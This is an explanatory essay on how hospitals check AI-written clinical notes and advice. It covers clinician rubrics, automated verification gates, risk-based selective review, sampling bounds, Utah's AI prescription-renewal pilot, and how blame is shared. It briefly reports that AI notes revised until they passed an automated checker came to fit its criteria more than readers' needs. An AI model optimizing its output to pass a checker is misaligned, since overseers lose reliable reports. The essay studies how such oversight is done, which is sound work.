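VeriDx also starts from the diseases the AI has named. If the woman has heart failure and the AI never mentions it, VeriDx doesn't activate the profile for heart failure. It can flag heart failure only if the profile for pulmonary embolism lists it as a similar condition. Building profiles for every specialty would take considerable work, and physicians would have to update them as guidelines changed.

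### Standards that clinicians write once

Clinicians can also write a reusable standard instead of reviewing every output. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* with Hyperscribe, an ambient scribe from the software company Canvas Medical. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics, which are weighted lists of what a good note for a particular visit should contain. The rubrics covered 823 cases, 736 of them from real visits.

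For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five AI-written notes, and chose the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote a rubric, usually with about five criteria, which a language model used to score the notes. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score in three attempts was higher than the worst note's highest score. A second clinician repeated the process independently, for a total of 1,646 rubrics.

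The clinicians reported a median of 18 minutes per case, and the whole effort took 919 hours. The software then applied the rubrics to 57,610 notes, 10 per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. If a physician needed 10 minutes to grade each note, as in the o3-mini study, grading them all would take about 9,600 hours. Testing an eighth version would require no additional clinician time.

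These rubrics can show whether an update has made the notes better or worse, which time logs can't. The median score rose from about 84% to 95% when Hyperscribe switched to newer models. Because the criteria list what a note should include, they can also detect omissions. But each rubric applies only to the visit it describes, so clinicians still have to check notes from new visits in some other way.

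The test for accepting a rubric was also fairly easy to pass. A rubric can separate the best note from the worst and still miss a wrong dose that none of its five criteria cover. In a companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reported that treatment plans were especially hard to turn into criteria. This is a serious weakness, because Asgari and colleagues found that major hallucinations were most common in the plan.

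A language model can also write rubrics, for about 2 cents each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, the note rankings from two clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other than with the ranking from a model's rubric. For the last three, the model's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' at least as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other, mainly because agreement between the clinicians' rubrics had fallen. Most notes now scored near the maximum, so there was less difference to rank. This makes the result weaker evidence for the model's judgment. Canvas Medical also funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

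Feedback from daily use can reveal mistakes that a fixed set of cases doesn't cover. One clinician reported that Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. A claim checker could miss this if it only confirmed that the conversation mentioned those problems, without checking whose they were. The developers changed the scribe's instructions to distinguish between patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to speech recognition that was better at telling speakers apart. Complaints of this kind then fell sharply.

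## Choosing which outputs a clinician must read

An automated checker can direct a clinician to a few claims in a draft, but a hospital with thousands of drafts also has to decide which ones a clinician must read. Under selective review, the hospital estimates how likely each draft is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. A clinician reads the high-risk drafts in full. The rest get a lighter reading, or only a random sample of them is checked.

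The order in which a clinician reads outputs should depend on both the estimated chance of an error and the estimated harm it would cause, as it does for single claims. A clinician should read an apixaban dose with a 1% chance of error before a letter to an insurer with a 10% chance, because a wrong dose could do much more harm.

### How the threshold changes workload and residual error

Suppose an AI tool writes 1,000 drafts, 40 of which contain a serious error, and software ranks them by risk. The riskiest 100 drafts contain 20 of the errors, the next 200 contain 12, the next 300 contain 6, and the last 400 contain 2. A physician takes 5 minutes to check a draft and catches 80% of the errors in the drafts they read. These invented numbers illustrate what happens as the hospital lowers the risk threshold for review and the physician reads more drafts.

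| Drafts read, riskiest first | Physician's time | Errors caught | Residual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 | 8 hours | 16 | 24 |
| 300 | 25 hours | 26 | 14 |
| 600 | 50 hours | 30 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 83 hours | 32 | 8 |

The physician catches an error for every 31 minutes of work in the riskiest 100 drafts, but only one for about every 21 hours in the last 400. Few hospitals would pay for those hours if the physician could spend them with patients, but skipping those 400 drafts lets one or two more errors through.

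Ranking may also help clinicians read more attentively, because attention fades when errors are rare, and one in five of the riskiest drafts is wrong, compared with one in 25 overall. The benefit of ranking depends on how well the risk score predicts errors. If the score were unrelated to errors, reading 300 drafts would catch about 10 errors and leave 30.

### Failures that an average hides

If the physician reads the riskiest 300 drafts, the 700 unread ones contain 8 errors, a rate of 1.1%. But the rate can be much higher for some patients. Suppose 20 of the 700 drafts are for patients with a rare disease, and all 8 errors are in those 20. Then 40% of the drafts for these patients are wrong.

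A risk score is especially likely to fail for such patients, because its developers had few examples of them to learn from. A random check of 100 unread drafts would include only about three of these patients, so the hospital could easily miss a pattern of errors among them. To find it, the hospital would have to check more drafts from small groups and report their error rates separately. Groups can also be defined by language, since British general practitioners reported that scribe errors were especially common in conversations not held in English.

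### Ways to set the threshold

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's confidence in its answer. Software can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigned to the words in the answer, or prompt the model for an estimate, and send every answer below 95% to a clinician. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the answers with 95% confidence are right. Even then, the tool in the apixaban example would probably have given its answer a high confidence score, despite the outdated creatinine result.

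Software can also ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers, which may differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. If six answers recommend 5 mg of apixaban and four recommend 2.5 mg, a clinician should review them. Repetition exposes errors that the model makes only some of the time, but ten answers that all start from the outdated creatinine would probably agree on the wrong dose. With free text, another model also has to judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing.

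Calibrated methods start from an error rate that the hospital is willing to accept. Clinicians judge a large set of past outputs as right or wrong. Software then finds the threshold that leaves the most outputs unread while keeping their error rate below the limit, with a margin for chance. Some of these methods are called conformal prediction. Calibrated methods give the hospital a stated error rate that it can test later. However, the rate holds only if new outputs resemble the ones clinicians judged, so a software update or a new type of question can make it invalid. The rate is also usually an average over all patients, which can hide the failures described above.

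Fixed clinical rules select outputs for review based on the patient and the decision instead of the model's behavior. A hospital might require a physician to read every anticoagulant dose, every draft about a child, and every reply to a message that mentions chest pain. The anticoagulant rule would have sent the apixaban answer to a physician regardless of the tool's confidence. Rules are easy to explain, and they take account of harm, which confidence and agreement don't measure. They are also crude, because a rule for all anticoagulants sends many correct doses to the physician, and a search for "chest pain" misses a patient who writes about pressure under the ribs. It probably makes sense to apply the rules first and then sort the remaining outputs by risk score.

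### An automated gate for visit notes

Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, built a gate that accepts some AI-written notes and escalates the others. A small model running on a single consumer computer wrote visit notes from 250 synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checked each note against the conversation. The gate accepted a note only if it met four conditions:

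- At least 90% of its claims were free of fabricated or inaccurate information.
- It included at least 90% of the key clinical facts.
- It scored at least 0.60 out of 1 for keeping information in the right section and the sections consistent with each other.
- It contained no unsupported claim that the checker rated as critical.

The small model had up to three attempts at each note. The gate accepted 188 notes (75.2%) and escalated the other 62 cases to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, instead of to a clinician. It accepted GPT-4.1's notes for 61 of those 62 cases.

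No clinician read any of the notes, so the study did not measure clinicians' time. The whole system cost about 20 cents per note, compared with 12 cents for using GPT-4.1 throughout. Automated checking accounted for 99% of the system's cost, and the small model needed more attempts, each of which had to be checked.

The workload depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering the completeness requirement from 90% to 82.5% would have reduced the number of escalated notes from 62 to 38, and lowering it to 70% would have reduced the number to 24. If clinicians had been reading the escalated notes, the 70% threshold would have cut their work by more than half. But nobody judged whether the additional notes accepted at the lower thresholds were safe.

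Fatehi and colleagues acknowledge that passing the gate shows that a note meets their rubric, not that it is clinically correct. Only 32.4% of the dataset's reference notes passed. The rest failed mostly because they contained too few of the facts on the checker's list. A good note is selective, so a physician might prefer some of the notes that the gate rejected.

Revising notes until they pass can also make them fit the checker's criteria instead of the reader's needs. Of the 183 notes that needed more than one attempt, 176 became more complete by the checker's count, but 165 became less similar to the reference note.

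The count of critical hallucinations in accepted notes was zero because the gate rejects every note in which the checker finds one, and the count leaves out any that the checker missed. The accepted notes resembled the reference notes more closely than the escalated ones did. The checker never used the reference notes, so this is some evidence that passing the gate reflects more than meeting its rules. A stronger test would have clinicians judge accepted notes from real visits. All the authors worked for Optum, a health services company.

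### Confidence signals beside the answer

Software can also show how doubtful each answer is and let the clinician decide how closely to read it. Qazi and colleagues tested this on 72 physicians with AI training. Each physician assessed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

A control group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a color-coded traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

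This result is encouraging because wrong suggestions lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the team's earlier trial. But the true benefit could be small. The physicians received both signals together, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

For selective review, the most important thing to know is how physicians perform when a signal is wrong, such as when a green light appears beside a wrong recommendation. The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they don't measure this. The average could rise even if physicians did worse on the cases with wrong signals, provided the correct signals helped enough on the others.

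False green lights are a concern because participants in the heart-sound experiment often gave up correct answers when a supposedly reliable system contradicted them. Using three different models should reduce false green lights, but all three could still be wrong if they receive outdated or incomplete information.

### Breast screening, the best-tested case

The evidence for selective review is much stronger in imaging. An early example is CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023. From past scans with known diagnoses, it learned when the AI's result was more reliable than the clinician's reading. For a new scan, it used the AI's score to decide whether to rely on the AI or defer to the clinician. The researchers tested it on stored scans, so they could not show how it would affect patients.

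The Swedish MASAI trial did follow patients. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, but in the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, according to Lund University. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis of the trial found a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading.

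*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) covers nearly 106,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
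| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. It succeeded narrowly, because the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. ecancer reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but that difference could be due to chance. The increase in the share of cancers found at screening is better supported. It appeared across ages and levels of breast density, and for invasive cancer, but not for cancer that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue. A hospital needs this kind of breakdown to find failures that don't show up in an average.

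The trial tested the routing and the marks on the images together, so the marks may explain some of the improvement. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the results support dropping the second reader for low-risk scans, which is a much smaller step than leaving AI-generated advice unread.

#### Why free text is harder to route

A mammogram is mainly used to tell whether a woman has breast cancer, and a biopsy or the next two years will generally settle the question. Researchers can therefore rank thousands of old scans by risk score, count the cancers at each level, and choose a threshold before any patient depends on it. They can later check whether the threshold was safe by counting interval cancers. Even so, the MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women, because fewer than 2 in 1,000 had an interval cancer.

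A free-text answer can contain a dozen claims, and a single risk score has to cover all of them. Errors may also never be apparent from the patient's outcome. If a discharge summary leaves out a seizure and the patient has another one, clinicians may not connect the second seizure to the omission. A patient can also do well despite bad advice.

Hospitals therefore have to pay clinicians to decide which past outputs were wrong. The VeriFact study showed that this work is slow and that clinicians often disagree. A hospital would need thousands of these judgments to set a threshold as carefully as the Swedish researchers could, and might need to repeat the work after a software update.

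### What a clean sample can show

A hospital that leaves some outputs unread can check a random sample of them to estimate how many are wrong. If the reviewers find no errors, the true rate may still be above zero. Suppose a share p of all outputs is wrong. The chance that n random outputs are all correct is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. If the true error rate were higher, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time.

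If 250 cases contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/250, or 1.2%, which still allows 12 errors in every 1,000 outputs. A single error among the 250 raises the bound to about 1.9%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires 3,000 cases without an error.

The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error in the sample. If they catch only a share d of the errors, the bound becomes 3/(nd). In the experiment with planted errors in message drafts, physicians caught about a third of them.

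| Cases checked, no errors found | Bound if reviewers catch every error | If they catch 80% | If they catch a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.125% | 0.3% |

An audit by tired reviewers can therefore make a tool look much safer than it is. Auditors could estimate d by planting a few known errors in the sample and counting how many the reviewers find.

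The size of the sample matters more than the percentage of outputs it represents. Checking 10% of 500 drafts gives 50 cases and a bound of about 6%, while checking 1% of 300,000 drafts gives 3,000 cases and a bound of 0.1%. The sample has to be random, and the result applies only to the version of the software that produced the drafts.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing staged review with real patients. The company Doctronic runs an AI service that renews existing prescriptions for $4 under an agreement in which the state waives certain rules. The review has three phases, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

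| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In every phase, fixed rules limit what the AI may do. It can renew only 192 listed drugs, none of them controlled substances, and it can't start a drug or change a dose. The patient submits a photo of the label or pill bottle, and the software compares it with the prescription history in Surescripts, a national network. A case goes to a physician if the history shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, or if there are possible complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any time.

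The Utah Department of Commerce's April letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), also confirmed the three phases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase one after about seven months. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news article from October, likewise says a physician had to approve every renewal.

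#### What the first 250 cases could establish

If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, the overall error rate would probably be below 1.2%. But the list runs from vitamin E to apixaban, and a low average could hide a high error rate for the dangerous drugs. Only 5 of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots, so if patients requested every drug equally often, six or seven of the first 250 renewals would be for drugs in that class. Seven renewals without an error would be compatible with an error rate of up to 35% for the class.

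Accounts differ on whether the 250-review requirement applies to each drug class. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class, while the agreement refers to the first 250 patients. The drug list has nine classes, so the Axios version would require 2,250 reviews and give each class its own bound of 1.2%.

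Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare describes a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review all 1,000. If they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.3% after 1,000 reviews, compared with 3% after 100.

#### What the reviewers found

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

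Doctronic publicly cites the 97% figure (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026), but the 91% figure is a better measure of how often a reviewer agreed with the AI. The second physician saw only the cases the first had doubts about, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review.

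A request for more information doesn't mean the renewal would have been harmful. An early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, states that Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Still, for every 100 requests with a decision, the AI recommended six or seven renewals that the first reviewer wouldn't approve without more information, and all of them could have gone to a pharmacy if no one had reviewed them before they were issued.

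The cautious threshold creates extra work for physicians. They considered 31% of the referrals unnecessary, or about 9 in every 100 requests. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. Removing only the unnecessary referrals would cut physicians' workload from referrals by almost a third, but a looser threshold would probably also approve some requests that needed a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state is in no hurry to make this change and regards overcaution as appropriate in a new system.

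#### Whether later sampling will be enough

The pilot is small. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 renewal requests from January through September, according to state data that the Utah radio station KUER first reported and Nonalgorithmic cites. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but even if someone had followed up with every patient, 600 renewals without harm would be compatible with an underlying harm rate of one in 200.

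At that volume, reviewing 10% of completed renewals in phase three would mean about seven checks a month, so reaching 3,000 checks would take more than 35 years. If the service grew to 30,000 renewals a month, 10% would be 3,000 checks a month. Utah could avoid this problem by requiring a minimum number of checks for each drug class instead of a percentage of all renewals.

Software changes complicate the count further. TechTarget describes commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warns that vendors may be able to change an AI tool significantly after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Clean cases from the old version would then be weak evidence about the new one. The staged approach is also spreading to riskier decisions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots, including one in which AI prescribes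 acne medication for the first time.

Sampling can also miss errors if reviewers see only what the AI collected. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which asked the state to suspend the pilot, argues that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, because patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Suppose the 81-year-old man from earlier asks to renew apixaban 5 mg. His pill bottle matches the prescription history, he has no new symptoms, and he says he has had his blood test. If the AI never obtains his creatinine result of 1.6, it could renew the full dose. A reviewer with the same information could agree, and the audit would count the renewal as correct.

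## Who is responsible for output that no one has fully checked

A hospital that reviews only selected AI output accepts that some errors will reach patients. Even clinicians who read every draft rarely check every claim. When an unchecked claim harms someone, "who is responsible" can mean who made the decision, who has to answer for it, or who pays for the harm.

A physician who signs an order for apixaban 5 mg for an 81-year-old man has decided the dose. If the man then has a serious bleed, his family will expect the physician to explain that decision, and a licensing board may ask about it. Compensation usually comes from a malpractice insurer or the hospital, though a court might order the software company to contribute. The hospital can therefore pay for a mistake it didn't make, and the physician can owe the family an explanation for an error that nobody could reasonably have expected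 them to catch.

Castro (2026), a physician, argues in *AI in clinical documentation* that a human must still be responsible for the consequences if AI writes the note. He warns that if the medical profession doesn't decide who is responsible for AI-assisted reasoning, a court will do so first. His principle leaves open which human is responsible, and for which consequences.

### What the rules require

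Four sets of rules in the United States and Europe cover much of the responsibility for AI output that no one has fully checked. They were written for different purposes, and none of them determines who compensates an injured patient. Only some take into account whether the clinician could realistically have reviewed the output.

#### US medical boards

State medical boards license US physicians and can discipline them. Their national federation, the FSMB, set out its position in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), which makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm.

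A physician who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a reason. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A physician who rejects the recommendation should document why. Physicians also remain responsible for reviewing records that AI helped write. Medical boards based 6% of their disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019 on inadequate records.

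The policy does not address whether the physician had time for the review. It calls for more scrutiny when a tool's function is closer to the practice of medicine, but that standard is based on risk. Its one concession to the limits of what physicians can know is that they need not explain step by step how a complex model reached its advice, though they should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it did so. This expectation is strange because a model's own explanation is not a reliable record of its reasoning. Physicians are much better able to explain why following the advice was good care, which the policy also requires.

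Under the policy, hospitals that choose AI tools should also educate physicians about them, share reports on their performance and review them regularly. But the boards have authority over physicians, not hospitals, so they can't discipline a hospital that does none of this. JD Supra notes that the policy is nonbinding, so each board decides how to apply it. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* likewise leaves ultimate clinical responsibility with the physician when a team provides the care.

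#### The US exemption for decision software

US law treats some medical software as a device, which can require the FDA's clearance or approval before sale. A 2016 law exempts certain software that advises clinicians, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
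2. It works with medical information, such as laboratory results, guidelines or drug labels.
3. It supports a clinician's judgment about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and does not replace it.
4. It enables the clinician to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The apixaban tool could plausibly qualify, because the FDA's examples include software that recommends how to use a drug according to its current label. The agency suggests that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the data the software needs, describing how they tested it, and alerting the clinician to missing or unexpected values. A tool that did this would show the creatinine of 1.4, but the physician would still have to find the newer result in the record.

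The FDA considers, to some extent, whether review is feasible. It excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It also says that urgency increases automation bias. According to the National Law Review, earlier guidance dealt with urgency mainly under the third condition, and the 2026 version ties it more closely to the fourth.

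However, this test is based on the software's intended use, not the clinician's actual workload. In one of the FDA's examples of exempt software, the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind the advice. Choosing a long-term dose of apixaban isn't urgent, so the tool could pass even if the physician had two minutes for the question and 19 more questions waiting. The FDA says developers may need to test usability in some cases, which could reveal this problem if the usability testing included a realistic workload.

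The exemption also makes the clinician's review more important. Software that qualifies can go on sale without the FDA having examined its accuracy, partly because clinicians are expected to judge each recommendation for themselves. If they can't do that in practice, the advice may not have been checked by anyone independent of the developer.

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the developers of high-risk AI systems, which include AI in many medical devices, and on the organizations that use them. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The commentary *EU AI Act human oversight* points out that a written procedure for checking the output is not enough, because the system itself has to make the check possible.

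Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay that criticizes a version of the article, argues that a more capable system is harder to supervise because users trust it more. Awareness is probably a weak remedy, since planted errors lowered physicians' scores in the Lahore trial even though the physicians had received AI training.

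The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital or other organization that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A physician with three minutes to check a 30-claim summary arguably lacks that support. This is the closest any of the four sets of rules comes to addressing whether the reviewer's working conditions allow a real review, but the requirement doesn't mention time, and nobody can enforce it yet.

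The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, according to the law firm CMS. A product already on the market by the relevant date doesn't have to meet the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit some duties where product law already gives equal protection. These include the duties in Article 14 but not the hospital's duties in Article 26.

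#### California's notice on AI messages

*California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024, text reproduced by AGORA) requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices to include a notice when they use generative AI to write to patients about their health. The notice must tell the patient that AI generated the message and explain how to contact a person. Messages about appointments or bills don't need one, and neither do messages that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed".

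The law does not define those words or specify how long the provider must spend on a message. If a physician edited a message without correcting an error in it, as happened in the planted-error experiment, the message would probably need no notice.

According to the California State Assembly's *AB 3030*, an earlier version of the bill required the notice even on reviewed messages and allowed it to mention the review. Patients would then have known both that AI generated the message and that it had been reviewed. The Medical Board of California (2024) lists the exemption for reviewed messages among the later amendments. Under the final law, a clinic that wants to avoid the notice has a reason to count a quick glance as a review.

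But the law is more realistic than the others in one respect, because it lets a clinic without time to review a message send it with a notice, so the patient at least knows to be careful. The notice doesn't make the advice safe or release a physician from the duties in FSMB's policy.

### The argument that sole blame is unfair

Ohde, Rost and Overgaard of the Mayo Clinic consider it unfair to blame the clinician who signed when review fails. The argument has four steps:

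1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had a fair chance to prevent it.
2. Clinicians often have no fair chance to check every claim in AI output.
3. Some harm will therefore come from errors that the clinician had no fair chance to catch.
4. The hospital and the developer could have reduced that harm, so it is unfair to blame the clinician alone.

Most people would accept the first step of the argument as a claim about blame, but not necessarily as a claim about who should pay. The law sometimes makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company was careful, because the injured person needs the money and the company can insure itself. The argument is therefore no reason to leave a patient uncompensated.

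There is good evidence for the second step. At the pace of the clinicians in the VeriFact study, checking a 30-claim hospital summary would take more than an hour. Having enough time isn't sufficient either. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, and 13% found none. The encounters were simulated, and experienced physicians might do better, but there is little support for a rule that depends on clinicians detecting errors reliably.

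The third step needs more care, because a physician who can't check all 12 claims in an answer can usually check any one of them. In the apixaban case, the dose was an obvious claim to check, and the physician could have prevented the harm with a single search for the newest creatinine result. The physician would have a much better excuse if the harm had come from a rare interaction in a long list of minor ones.

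It would therefore be fair to judge clinicians by whether they chose sensible checks, given the time available and what they knew about the tool. A physician who signed an anticoagulant dose without reading it would still be at fault. This standard would also ease the accountability paradox, because physicians would no longer have to answer for every line of a report.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technological system and those behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts concentrated on the operators' mistakes,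 although misleading instruments or a sudden handover from the autopilot had helped to cause them.

A clinician who signs hundreds of drafts can end up in the same position. The hospital chose the tool and the pace of work, the developer produced the error, and only the clinician's name is on the note. The comparison has limits, because a physician with a draft reply can usually stop and look something up, while the pilots of Flight 447 had minutes to save the aircraft. Elish's concept is a reason to examine the whole system before blaming one person, but it doesn't show that the person did nothing wrong.

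### Objections

A physician's share of the blame should depend partly on whether they could have refused to use AI without a penalty. FSMB's policy attaches responsibility "once a physician chooses to use AI", which reflects the view that clinicians can decline. A physician who opens a chatbot on their own initiative has that choice, but it is more limited for an employee whose hospital has installed an AI scribe and shortened visits on the assumption that notes now take less time. That physician can delete a draft and write the note unaided, but the schedule no longer leaves time for it.

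Clinicians rely on many things they can't recheck. A physician doesn't repeat the chemistry behind a creatinine result or reexamine every biopsy that a pathologist has read. It seems odd to demand more checking for AI, but treating it the same way would also mean sharing the blame for errors. Laboratories run control samples to detect faulty equipment, and a named pathologist signs the biopsy report. If the laboratory mixes up two samples, few people would blame only the physician who trusted the result. Clinicians could trust AI output in the same way if somebody measured its errors and took responsibility for them. A general-purpose model is much harder to test than a creatinine assay, so clinicians would have to limit that trust to uses that someone has tested.

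The most serious objection is that patients need one person who answers to them. A patient with a complication shouldn't have to write to a software company, a hospital committee and a physician, each of whom blames the others. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue that clinicians should keep this role in a 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

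Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed physicians at some diagnostic tasks. They argue that choosing a treatment is different, because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. Trials and guidelines often don't fit a patient with several diseases or unusual goals, so good care may depart from the technically correct answer, and someone has to answer for that departure. They also think accountability improves the decision, because a clinician who will answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

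Parsons and Rodman's argument supports having a clinician decide and explain, but it doesn't show that the clinician should take all the blame for a false laboratory value in the draft. They add that ownership is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. By that standard, a physician who signs an unread note does not own the decision, and a hospital that leaves physicians no time to think undermines the accountability it wants from them. A personal stake plausibly improves decisions, but it can also push a physician toward unnecessary tests.

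### Ways to divide responsibility

An alternative is to hold each party responsible for what it controls: clinicians for the decision, hospitals for the working conditions, and developers for the product.

| | Duty | Record that would show it was met | Who pays for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Make the decision and resolve each flagged claim | The evidence opened for each flag, the action taken, and a short reason for the decision | The hospital, through scheduled time |
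| Hospital | Set review thresholds, audit the output and provide enough staff | The approved threshold and its expected errors, audit results, and minutes scheduled for review | The hospital, or insurers and patients through its fees |
| Developer | State error rates for each version and keep them accurate | Test methods and results, and notices of changes | The developer, and its customers through the price |

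#### Clinicians

Under this arrangement, the clinician is responsible for the treatment decision and for every claim that an automated checker flags, but not for an unflagged detail that they had no particular reason to doubt. If they notice an error, they have to act on it even if the checker didn't flag it. They still need to know the facts on which the decision depends. For apixaban, those include the patient's creatinine, because a physician who hasn't seen it can't justify the dose.

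Sign-off can easily become a formality. If the hospital requires a click on each flag, busy clinicians will learn to click without checking. If a log shows that a clinician signed a 500-word summary after four seconds, the clinician didn't read it, but a long time on the screen doesn't prove that anyone checked it. A better test would be to plant known errors in practice drafts, away from real care, and see whether clinicians catch them.

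Flags can also shift blame to clinicians. A hospital or developer that fears lawsuits could flag almost everything, which would return all the work of checking to clinicians while making the system look thorough in the records. The hospital should therefore limit flags to the number that clinicians have time to resolve, and take responsibility for the output left unflagged.

#### Hospitals

A hospital that sends only some drafts to a clinician has made a decision about risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, whoever decides that physicians will read only the riskiest 300 accepts about 14 serious errors to save 58 hours of physician time. The hospital should record that estimate and who approved it, along with the results of audits large enough to test it.

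The medical profession has begun to ask for this kind of institutional role. In an ethics paper published in August 2026, the American College of Physicians calls for local governance throughout an AI project's life, with duties scaled to clinical risk, as Psychiatric Times (2026) reports. According to epocrates, the college considers local governance essential because the FDA's review of AI devices is still quite limited.

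Hospital oversight can become a formality too. A committee may approve a threshold because it fits the budget, without looking at the errors it allows. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that organizations asked to document human oversight often point to an organizational chart and assume it is enough. A chart identifies the reviewer but doesn't show whether they had the time or authority to reject anything.

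This division of responsibility is harder to apply to small practices. A physician who works alone has the duties of both the clinician and the hospital, and can't audit 3,000 outputs. They would need to share audits with other practices or rely on the developer's figures. Otherwise they would be responsible for everything, as they are under FSMB's policy.

#### Developers

Developers are in the best position to measure how often their software is wrong, because they can test each version on many cases before release. For an error rate to be useful, the developer has to specify what they counted. For the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, a developer could truthfully advertise that only 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination, but a hospital would learn much more from the number of major hallucinations and omissions per note.

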